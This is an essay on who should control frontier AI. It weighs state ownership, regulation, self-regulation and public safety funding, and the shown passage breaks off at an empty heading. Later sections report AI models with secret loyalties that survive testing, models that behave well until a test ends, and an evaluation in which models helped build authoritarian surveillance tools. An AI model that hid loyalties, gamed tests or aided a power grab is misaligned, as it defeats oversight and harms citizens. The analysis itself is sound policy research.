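# Government control of powerful AI, industry self-regulation and publicly funded safety research

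## What is being compared: state ownership, indirect control, regulation, self-regulation and research funding

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. In late 2026 a handful of private companies build nearly all of them. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google "and a few others"; the others include Elon Musk's xAI and a group of Chinese firms that work under closer state guidance than the American ones. Cost keeps the group small. The largest training runs, the computations that produce a new model, were heading for tens of billions of dollars each when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) was written. It concludes that no university, start-up or open-source group could still afford them, which leaves five to ten very large companies in the world. Anthropic floated on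 the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

Control of these systems matters because of what they can now do. Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company released it only to selected technology firms and to organisations that look after critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A larger worry is recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim and colleagues report that by November 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some people expected recursive self-improvement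 as early as the following summer. Governments that wait too long to restrain AI may also lose the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) attributes that danger to better algorithms, the spread of AI hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models.

The dispute concerns only these few systems. Khanna separates foundation models from the chips, power and data centres beneath them, and both from the thousands of firms that build applications. Preventing a catastrophe does not require the state to own applications such as delivery apps. The case for state control is strongest for foundation models, and "AI" refers to them from here on.

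### Five arrangements, from most state power to least

The term "nationalisation" describes the options poorly, because a government can decide a great deal without owning anything. The Cairo Review suggests asking instead who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has final authority.

At one end of the range, the state owns the developers or replaces them with its own project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single project under direct government control builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The government might not have to take over any company, because nobody else could train a frontier model if its project absorbed enough of the available computing power. Elected politicians are now proposing state ownership. As Ma (2026) reported in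 June, Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would give the US government half of the AI companies. Neither the US nor China has yet nationalised a leading developer.

Indirect control is government power over a company that the government does not own. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and companies' dependence on public contracts, and rarely with a seizure. In June 2026, for instance, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release. Chinese officials have more such tools, including model registration, the allocation of computing power and administrative guidance, so they have less reason to take over a company.

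Under independent regulation, a public body applies binding rules to private developers but does not build or direct their systems. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which includes provisions for general-purpose models. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI. Belfield sketches how such a regime might develop. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. They would meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff, and open their data centres to auditors. Finally, a regulator could block a model's release until independent tests showed it to be acceptably safe. The company would still choose what to build and for whom.

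Under self-regulation, companies write their own safety rules, alone or as an industry, and enforce them without legal compulsion. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is an example. Most large developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Existing laws still apply. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock summarise the libertarian version, which they associate with the policy analyst Adam Thierer: the government enforces existing laws, helps industry set voluntary standards, and otherwise lets developers experiment without asking permission.

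The last option is public research funding, where the state chooses which projects to pay for but has no say over the companies. The sums can be large. In July 2026, US federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and its 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). But those projects use AI to speed up science and are not safety research, which is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended, test them and limit the harm they can do.

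Unlike the other four options, research funding can accompany any of the others. A government could nationalise every laboratory and still hand out grants. A policy of funding research instead is therefore incomplete without a decision about who controls the companies in the meantime. Under the position examined here, the companies control themselves.

### Regulation is not government control

Much of the debate conflates independent regulation with government control. For example, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that nationalisation would bring "extensive review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates". A government can impose all of these through a regulator without owning any shares. The article also recommends "generally applicable regulations" as the sensible alternative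 to ownership, so the institute evidently does see a difference, but a reader could easily conclude that every licence is a step towards state socialism.

Supporters of state control also blur the line between ownership and regulation. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argue for nationalising parts of the industry, a case Khanna sets out and mostly rejects. They cite nuclear technology, which they say governments everywhere keep under state control. That is true of warheads, but private utilities run many American power reactors under licence from a regulator that owns none of them. The nuclear precedent therefore supports strict regulation at least as well as it supports state ownership.

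Forms of government control should be compared by whether the state can only forbid conduct, under rules that bind every developer alike, or can also direct it, rather than by how strict they are. A report commissioned by California's governor, published in November 2026, called for the state to have power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. An official with those powers could halt a company's work but could not tell it to build a weapon, serve a particular agency or change its model's answers about the governor. An owner or a dominant customer can tell it to do all three.

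Critics of regulation are right that the line between regulation and government control can move. The Cairo Review describes a government that first demands reports and test results, then attaches conditions to releases, then draws the laboratories into classified work, and takes them over only if all that fails or a crisis comes. In this account, the early stages look just like regulation. The same article describes federal agencies becoming evaluators, early users and national-security partners of the laboratories at the same time. An agency that tests a model for safety and also wants to use it in a cyber operation does not fit the definition of an independent regulator, even if its statute calls it one.

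### The harms

Five harms recur in the arguments for and against each arrangement. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct them. Misuse means that an AI system follows the instructions of a user who wants to cause harm, for example by making a new pathogen or breaking into the power grid.

Another harm is seizure of power, in which a few people use AI to escape the checks that others place on them. Both camps cite this harm to support their position. Baig and Annett fear companies whose economic power becomes political power, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, opposes leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction "in the hands of oligarchs". The R Street Institute fears the government, and quotes the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff's warning that a state monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and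 distort the production of knowledge itself".

Stagnation is the loss of useful progress. Khanna expects that nationalised laboratories might well produce safer AI, but that it would very likely arrive later and be less capable. However, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said in November 2026 that people would probably need to slow the approach to superintelligence in some way. The last harm is unfair distribution of the benefits. Baig and Annett argue that the public has a claim to a dividend because taxpayers paid for decades of the underlying research and members of the public produced the training data.

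*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds the danger that AI upsets the balance of power between states and sets off military escalation. This danger is greatest for state projects, but a rival state may see even a loose tie between a government and a laboratory as preparation for conflict.

There is no common unit for measuring these harms. Someone who is most worried about human extinction can reasonably accept a good deal of stagnation to avoid it, while someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched will find the same trade absurd. People disagree about institutions partly because they disagree about which harm is most likely.

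### Demsetz's objection

Arguments in this debate typically find a fault in one institution and conclude in favour of another. The economist Harold Demsetz explained what is wrong with this reasoning in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which contrasts two ways of judging policy. The "nirvana approach" compares an existing, flawed arrangement with an ideal and calls the existing one inefficient because it falls short. The "comparative institution approach" compares real arrangements with one another. It may still use an ideal as a standard, but it measures every candidate against that standard and picks the one that comes closest.

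Demsetz was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore finance research. Demsetz replied that examining only the market cannot show whether the government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), which is sympathetic to Demsetz, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and then gives the prize to the second without watching them skate.

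Demsetz named three fallacies that follow from the habit. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is the skating judge's mistake. The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat anything missing from a market as a failure, even when supplying it would cost more than it is worth. No one calls mining inefficient because companies leave some iron ore in the ground. The "people could be different" fallacy is to blame an institution for traits that people would bring to any other institution. If managers avoid risk, officials do too, and they may fear losing an election more than managers fear losing money.

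This history is awkward for the position under study. Its proposal that the state should pay for research that companies neglect is Arrow's, applied to AI safety, and Demsetz's objection applies to grant committees as much as to ministries. Even experts find it hard to be consistent here. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's own paper on property rights, published two years before his objection, is a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

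Both sides of the AI debate make the mistake of comparing real institutions on the other side with the results they hope for from their own. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) describes how market incentives co-opted two companies whose founders had promised to serve humanity. It proposes turning the companies into national laboratories "under democratic control" if they fail financially. Democratic control is a hoped-for result, since a federal department would run the laboratories under whichever administration holds office. The article's appeal to America's public record in space and telecommunications is the right kind of evidence, but it needs to include the failures as well as the successes.

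The R Street Institute makes the opposite error, comparing real governments with a textbook market. It cites governments behaving badly: a broadcasting regulator threatening licences over news coverage, and a White House using its special stake in a steel company to keep an unprofitable plant open. But it describes the market as thousands of entrepreneurs trying out diverse ideas, which fits the makers of AI applications well enough but not the five to ten companies with training budgets in the billions.

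Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, have met people who make this mistake. On the If Anyone Builds It page *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* they recall policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who say that regulation will fix the problem. Each group believes the other is competent to handle the problem, although neither claims to be.

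Demsetz's method has limits for AI. No country has run a state project to build general intelligence, and no AI regulator has a long record, so part of the comparison must rely on analogies with nuclear power, aviation or telecommunications. The method is also better suited to problems where a society can try an arrangement and switch if it does badly. Voters can reverse a bad postal policy at an election, but they may not be able to reverse a seizure of power or a loss of control, so an arrangement that usually works slightly better but sometimes fails beyond repair could be the worse choice.

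### The position as a set of premises

The position under study combines arguments from several sources. The doubts about bans and detailed requirements, and the idea of research grants, come from *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010). The warnings about politics come from opponents of nationalisation such as the R Street Institute. Stated as strongly as these sources allow, the combined argument is as follows.

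1. Frontier AI is, or soon will be, powerful enough that bad design or bad owners could do damage nobody can undo.
2. Governments cannot escape the problem with a ban, because rival states gain militarily from AI and no inspector could verify that all of them had stopped.
3. A state that controls frontier AI holds it alongside an army, a police force and the power to tax, so government control threatens a worse concentration of power than private ownership does.
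4. Government control would not make the systems safer, and might make them less safe.
5. Officials would use their control for political ends: to reward friends, punish critics and shape what models tell people.
6. Governments do not know enough to specify what a safe system must do, so detailed requirements would miss their target.
7. Independent regulation offers no way out, because it turns into government control or comes to serve the firms it oversees.
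8. Companies that police themselves, under ordinary law and in competition with one another, would keep the risks lower than the state would, and none of them would monopolise the technology.
9. Private buyers pay for too little safety research, because everyone can use the results whether or not they paid, and public grants can fill the gap without giving the state control.

Therefore the state should pay for safety research and leave the building and release of frontier AI to the companies.

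Even if the premises about concentrated power, safety and political abuse are all true, they count only against government control. They give no reason to prefer self-regulation to an independent regulator, so the argument also needs the seventh premise, which its defenders state least often. The eighth premise is the most exposed to Demsetz's objection. Only the companies' own record can support it, not evidence that governments behave badly.

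## The 2010 proposal to fund safe AI instead of regulating it

Several of these premises go back to a 2010 essay by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. At the time, AI was best known for winning at chess and steering cars through city traffic. McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued ten years earlier that people would be unable to control machines far more intelligent than themselves. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up the research that leads to such machines. McGinnis thought this impossible and proposed that the US government fund research into "friendly AI" instead.

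The phrase came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. McGinnis used it to mean AI with human-like abilities that will not decide on its own to harm people. His definition covers loss of control but leaves out misuse and the seizure of power.

### Why McGinnis thought a ban would fail

McGinnis's argument begins with war, where the US military had gone from ten Predator drones in use in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. He thought robots might do most of the fighting within 25 years, and that no government would give up such an advantage alone. If the United States did, he argued, the whole world would lose. America benefits more than any other country from global peace, so in his view it has the most reason to pay for keeping it, and hostile states would gain more from building AI if America had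 renounced it.

The alternative is a treaty, which would require verification. McGinnis took Iran and North Korea as evidence that international bodies could not police even nuclear weapons. He expected AI to be much harder to police because a bomb needs a few known technologies and a large industrial plant, while human-level AI might be reached in many ways, some still undiscovered, and the research "can be done in a garage" or at institutions no richer than a college. For the same reason, he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, who could earn a great deal by breaking it.

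For enforcement, Joy proposed a kind of Hippocratic oath in which scientists and engineers would swear off dangerous AI research. McGinnis replied convincingly that many would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecast, that governments would not let their scientists keep it, and that industry would pay people to break it. He added that even people who took the oath honestly could not tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

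All of this counts against a ban, but only part of it counts against "complex regulations", though McGinnis wrote as if all of it did. A rule that developers must test a model before releasing it takes them some time and money, and a country that is ahead of its rivals can spend some of both without losing its lead. Such a country does not need its rivals to adopt the same rule, or inspectors to check that they have. To argue against regulation that stops short of a ban, McGinnis has to rely on a separate claim about what governments know.

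### Grants instead of rules or prizes

McGinnis believed that friendly AI was achievable because machines do not inherit the human desire for power. Evolution made animals put their own welfare first, but developers don't have to build computers that way. He acknowledged that AI systems might develop a will to power if developers bred them by making them compete with one another, or that one might emerge from some line of research. But he thought AI was more likely to be indifferent to human welfare, which programmers could fix by programming it to weigh human values.

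This step is much less convincing now. Developers train frontier models on data and feedback instead of writing values into them line by line. Unwanted goals that emerge in training are therefore a central worry, though McGinnis mentioned them only in passing, as an exception.

McGinnis argued that the government could not simply order developers to build friendly AI because it "lacks the knowledge to issue a set of clear requirements" and could not even describe the finished product. He argued that this lack of knowledge also made prizes unsuitable. He cited research finding that innovation prizes work when the goal is difficult but feasible, success is easy to measure, and an impartial judge pays out predictably. Unlike a prize for the first non-stop flight between two cities, a prize for friendly AI does not meet these conditions, and McGinnis doubted that the government could define milestones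 on the way to it either.

With a grant, the funder pays for the work in advance and only has to judge whether a project looks promising. McGinnis modelled his proposal on the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research, where panels of scientists choose among applications. For AI, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that advanced the technology and came with suitable safeguards. The programme would be "quite modest and inexpensive" at first and could grow once it had shown results. He also suggested that governments consider using peer review more generally for technical questions that officials cannot settle by decree.

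If nobody can define friendly AI well enough to award a prize for it, it may also be hard to show that grants are bringing it closer. Panels can still tell good science from bad, but they may have no measure of success as clear as the number of patients who recover, which a medical funder can eventually count.

### Rival proposals from the same period

In a footnote, McGinnis distinguished his view from the Singularity Institute's. Both thought relinquishment hopeless, but he read the Institute as wanting the government not to intervene, whereas he wanted it to help friendly AI prevail over less friendly kinds. He cites *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) does reject regulation but recommends "selective support", which means choosing a technology one favours and speeding up its development. Anyone can begin doing this without first winning political power. McGinnis proposed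 much the same policy, with the government providing the money.

Yudkowsky made a more detailed case against regulation than McGinnis did. He expected lawmakers to adopt whatever sounded plausible, which in 2001 meant unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such commands would not work. He also doubted that laws could enforce the qualities that matter. If a law requires modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts, programmers who do not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He thought a review board could do some good if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the better projects. He preferred to trust that the cleverest researchers would have the most advanced projects.

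Some of this also applies to grant panels. A committee of eminent scientists will tend to favour its own theory of safety, and Yudkowsky warned that elevating any one theory would be "poisonous to continued progress". But if a grant panel backs the wrong theory, it wastes public money, whereas a licensing board would bind every developer to the mistake. This is the best reason to prefer grants when little is known, and McGinnis could have made more of it.

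Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did not think clever researchers were much of a safeguard. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that their employers would decide what the machines valued, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He thought only regulation backed by a strong public movement could make the machines serve everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that no supporter of regulation had yet been able to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, and he challenged Hibbard to do so. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard answered that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, but he conceded that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate.

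Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, agreed with McGinnis that a ban was unlikely and added that nobody could say what to ban. A workshop of a dozen specialists had tried to devise tests for progress towards general intelligence and reached no definitive conclusion. The same learning software could also serve a search engine, a trading firm or a future general intelligence. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an AI system called OpenCog, leaned towards developing AI in the open, as volunteers had developed the Linux operating system, so that outsiders could find the flaws. They thought a secret elite would be unreliable even if it had good intentions, because outsiders might seize its work or a member might defect with it.

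The obvious risk of openness is that terrorists copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of published knowledge about dangerous technologies, apparently because their members rarely had the engineering skill. They called their preference for openness intuitive and said that nobody could weigh the two sides rigorously. Terrorists' lack of expertise is less reassuring now, because a capable AI model can supply much of the missing skill.

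Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wanted the government to review dangerous research before it went ahead. According to Mises Daily, a libertarian publication that considers the state the greatest catastrophe of all, his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) proposes that a federal agency weigh the costs and benefits of each project that might cause a scientific accident. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner insists that protective measures "cannot be left to scientists", whereas McGinnis wanted scientists on his panels.

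Parson (2007), however, notes in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance. Parson also thought Posner had underdeveloped the cost-benefit method and applied it inconsistently. A board that used the method on AI would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and experts' estimates vary wildly.

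Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy later surveyed the proposed responses to catastrophic risk from AI. They classed both Posner's board and McGinnis's grants as regulation of research, even though McGinnis had offered grants as an alternative to regulation. The grouping makes some sense because in both cases the state is trying to steer what researchers do. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation faced great difficulties but was still among the most promising responses for the medium term. Governments had brought many other technologies under international rules, and they considered an AI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. For the long term, they put more hope in technical work of the kind McGinnis wanted to fund, such as research on AI that learns human values. A government that agrees with them would regulate AI to gain time for this research and would also fund it.

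### What happened to the garage

Some AI work in 2010 could fairly be called garage research, but only a few very large companies can now afford frontier training. Hibbard predicted this in 2003, writing that the most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" and not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. According to the wiki article *Regulation and AI Risk*, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer argued in 2015 that the growing role of governments and large corporations in AI could make regulation possible after all.

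According to Parson's review, governments can easily control risky experiments in particle physics, because the facilities are so large and expensive that building them is already a public decision. But they can hardly control the knowledge behind biological weapons, because the relevant skills are cheap to acquire and widely dispersed. McGinnis in effect treated AI like biological weapons, but frontier training has turned out to be more like particle physics, since a company cannot easily hide a data centre that fills several buildings and uses as much electricity as a city. He did, however, limit his claim about enforcement to "current levels of technology".

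Monitoring is easier than he thought, but it still isn't easy, because an inspector who finds a data centre does not yet know what is running inside it. Small groups may also catch up. Better methods and cheaper chips bring last year's most advanced models within their reach, and a company that publishes a model's trained parameters gives it to them at once. Similarly, Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that if leading countries gave up AI, growing computing power would bring it within reach of non-compliant nations, then of smaller factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". Regulators can probably watch each new capability for a while after it first appears, but nobody knows for how long.

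Regulators can also use the size of a training run to help decide what to restrict, a question Goertzel and Pitt raised. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold is crude, and an efficient model below it could still be dangerous, but officials can apply it without first defining intelligence.

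McGinnis's plan is also weaker now that powerful AI can't be built in a garage. He expected public support to give developers a reason to take safety seriously, and he hoped the supported projects would keep a lead in computing power so that friendly AI could help guard against the unfriendly kind. A modest grant programme might well back the first project to build human-level AI if a college could do it, but frontier training now costs too much for such a programme to fund. Grants today buy research findings, which AI companies are free to use or ignore. The essay doesn't address how to get companies to use them, because McGinnis expected the researchers he wanted to fund to build the AI themselves. A modern version of the plan needs something else to make companies use the findings, whether competition, the threat of lawsuits or regulation.

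### What officials do not know

McGinnis's claim about official ignorance has held up much better, since nobody in government can write down a design that guarantees safe AI. *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (Mangu-Ward, 2024) made the point more combatively, asking why anyone would expect politicians to find a way forward when the best technologists were struggling to see one. Yudkowsky had made the legal version of the argument in 2001, when he said he did not believe any law could guarantee a friendly AI if followed and also let a court verify that it had been followed.

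This does not imply that governments should leave the companies alone. The companies cannot write down such a design either, and they still have to decide whether to release each model. Holding this ignorance against officials alone commits Demsetz's "grass is always greener" fallacy. An argument for self-regulation would have to show that companies handle their ignorance better, for instance because they see problems sooner or lose more from their mistakes.

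A regulator also does not always need a specification. McGinnis's medical example weakens his argument on this point, because the US government regulates new drugs as well as funding medical research. The Food and Drug Administration forbids companies to sell a new drug until it has seen evidence from trials that the drug is safe and works, but it does not tell chemists which molecule to make. An AI regulator could likewise demand the reports, security measures and tests that Belfield sketches, even if it did not know how to build a safe model.

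The harder objection is that AI is more difficult to test than drugs. Doctors broadly agree on what counts as a successful drug trial. Unlike a drug, a capable AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. The knowledge premise is therefore a strong argument against detailed rules on how to design AI, and a reason for caution about licences that depend on test results. It is a much weaker argument against duties to report and to keep models secure.

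### An essay in favour of speed

The argument is meant to support state funding for safety research. McGinnis also wanted AI to develop faster, as the title *Accelerating AI* suggests. He thought that biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields were advancing faster than governments could understand them, and that AI could analyse the evidence and serve as "a fire alarm" for their dangers. He thought it could also calm unfounded fears that might otherwise block useful inventions. He welcomed military robots too. He expected them to make armies less reliant on lethal force, since a robot does not need to kill in self-defence. His book *Accelerating Democracy* (2013) made the case again in a chapter also titled "Accelerating AI".

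Other writers of the period wanted AI developed sooner because they thought this would be safer. Yudkowsky reasoned that growing computing power makes AI easier to build but not easier to build safely, so delay would let less able and less careful people into the field. Goertzel and Pitt thought that the same ideas would yield slower progress with the tools of 2012 than with the better ones of 2022, so an early start would give work on ethics more time to keep up. Both arguments depend on hardware improving at a pace that AI progress doesn't affect. But success in AI has attracted enormous spending on chips and data centres, so an early start can also bring powerful hardware sooner.

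McGinnis's grant panels would choose projects that make AI both more capable and safer. A funder today who worries that AI is already moving too fast would have doubts about such projects, because gains in capability leave less time to solve the remaining safety problems. That funder would prefer research that improves safety and does little or nothing for capability, but such research would not qualify under McGinnis's criteria.

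## How control of advanced AI could let a few people seize power

An AI system that simply carried out every order would meet McGinnis's definition of friendly AI, and it would be ideal for someone who wanted to take over a country. The strongest argument against state control starts from this danger, which exists even if AI works exactly as its owner intends. The argument applies most to governments because they already command armies and police forces. Its fullest version is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

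### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have kept serving human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation. A government that could use machines instead of people would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous or content. Forethought compares it to a government that gets its money from oil or minerals instead of taxes, and so tends to become less accountable to the public.

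Coups also need helpers. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a leader who holds office gradually strips the courts and the legislature of their power to object, as Venezuela's leaders did. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2025) on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can win. Hardly any soldiers want to fight their compatriots, so most will side with whoever looks likely to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think.

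Human refusal is an unreliable check on attempts to seize power. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200, and all of them had willing or frightened helpers. Refusal is much more reliable in established democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. They therefore don't want to be the first to join a plot that everyone else will resist.

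### AI staff loyal to one leader

The most direct way to remove this check is to replace the people who might refuse with AI systems that are "loyal" to one person, meaning that developers have trained them to put that person's instructions above the law and everyone else's wishes. This makes a coup possible only if AI can do the work of officials and soldiers, including controlling drones and robots without a human operator. Governments must also have given AI that work, and the systems must side with the leader when an order conflicts with the law.

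A head of state could arrange all of this in the open. Operators have always controlled military machines and been responsible for using them lawfully. A president could argue that military AI should likewise obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told Filan that an army of robots loyal to the president would clearly go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids one. The framers did not foresee the question. The threat of war would make such a system easier to push through, because critics would seem to be delaying the country's defence over a theoretical worry.

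The leader could seize power by automating only part of the army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. Davidson thought a tenth of the machines could be enough if they were loyal to the leader and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Some governments already want to replace officials with AI. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, and that the advantages are that they need no salary and the police will not search their homes. Gunitsky adds that they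 will not run onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as a real television employee did after the invasion of Ukraine.

### An unlawful order, with human staff and with AI staff

Suppose a president is about to lose a close election and orders the army to seize the ballots in three cities before officials finish counting them. The order has to pass through several people, any of whom might refuse.

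| Step | With human staff | With AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legal justification | Government lawyers can decline to write it, or resign | A model drafts it in minutes, unless its training makes it refuse |
| Formal order | The defence secretary can refuse to sign | The secretary is probably still human, but the president needs to find only one loyalist |
| Operational plan | Generals and military lawyers can object, stall or demand the order in writing | A model plans the operation, unless its training makes it refuse |
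| Seizure of the ballots | Every officer and soldier can refuse at the door | Robots take the ballots, unless their software rejects the order or someone else can switch them off |
| Secrecy | Hundreds of people know, and any of them can call a journalist or a judge | A handful of people know, and outsiders see the records only if the law already gives them access |
| Aftermath | Civil servants, power workers and lorry drivers can strike | AI keeps the government and the power stations running, so a strike does much less damage |

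When human staff refuse an order, their refusal can matter even if it does not stop the order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the public was outraged, and Nixon was out of office within ten months. A machine's refusal would cause no such scandal unless somebody heard about it.

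AI staff also make far fewer independent decisions than human staff. Each soldier decides whether to obey an order, but copies of one model will tend to all make the same decision. If the developers trained the model well to refuse unlawful orders, the president faces a firmer refusal than any human army could offer, but otherwise no copy refuses. Whether unlawful orders are refused depends on earlier decisions by a much smaller group, the people who train the model and approve its instructions, so the president in the example would do better to start with them, years before the election.

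In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested how five leading models respond to such orders, using 138 scenarios that included requests to help build systems for mass surveillance and for hunting down a company's critics. When the request was explicit, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models always resisted, while xAI's Grok complied about half the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek nearly 80% of the time. But when Hall asked for a small technical change to software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from its code, all five nearly always complied. OpenAI's model, for instance, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour.

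Newer models have replaced all five, so the percentages are out of date. The contrast is still worrying, because an official who wanted the ballots could ask separately for lorry routes, duty rosters and door codes, without asking any model to steal an election. Hall also points out that the tests used the models available to customers, so they cannot show what someone with special access inside a government or a laboratory could make a model do.

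### Hidden loyalties

Developers could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, which would be harder to oppose than an open one because nobody else would know about it. The system might appear to serve the army or the civil service while working for someone outside the chain of command. A senior executive at an AI company is most likely to arrange this, though a government official, an employee or a foreign intelligence service might try. For the plan to work, the hidden loyalty would have to survive testing, and important institutions would have to adopt the system or later systems that it helped to build.

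In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would involve many technical steps by people who might talk, and because the deception developers could train into models at the time was easy to discover. Both obstacles shrink as AI takes over AI research. An executive whose researchers were obedient AI systems would need no human accomplices, and a compromised system could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The loyalty might then have been planted several generations before the model that the army inspects when buying.

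An executive would still run serious risks. Davidson told Filan that someone might invent a better test five years later, apply it to a stored copy of the model and expose the plot. He also doubted that one company's model would run the armed forces directly. He expected hundreds of specialised systems instead, and it might be very hard to keep secret control of them all while military engineers checked the designs for Chinese sabotage.

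Filan suggested that fear of losing control of the AI might also deter an executive from attempting a coup. If a model can hide its loyalty from every outside auditor, it might be hiding something from the executive too, and the coup could end with the AI in charge. Davidson did not find this very reassuring, because the company would know which tests it had trained the model to pass and could keep better tests for itself. But he accepted that a plotter would want to rush the company's AI into the army ahead of competitors, and that anyone who took loss of control seriously would hesitate to do that.

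### Exclusive access to the best systems

A group whose AI was far better than everyone else's might be able to seize power without having loyal machines inside the government. It could use superhuman hacking skills to take over the army's robots, or design weapons and make them in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm. It could also use AI for political strategy and propaganda. These abilities are much less dangerous when many people have them, because potential victims can use AI to defend themselves. So the danger depends on the group having a large lead and keeping its best systems to itself.

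The largest American developers have been within a few months of one another in capability. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this may not last, because if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast one. The police, the army and rival companies might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that company. The leading company could also stop selling its best model and use it only internally. A head of state could get the same advantage by taking over the leading developer or by demanding special access on national security grounds.

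Precautions against misuse make this problem worse. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also left fewer people able to match those who had it. The more dangerous a capability is, the stronger the reasons for restricting it, and the more power the restriction gives to those who keep access. Senior executives may exempt themselves from the restrictions, arguing that monitoring would slow them down.

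Exclusive access is also the most speculative of these dangers. Davidson was unsure whether it would be enough for a coup by itself, unless one accepts what he called the more "sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. Someone with such access would more obviously use it to get advice on installing loyal systems in the army and the civil service.

### Presidents, generals and chief executives

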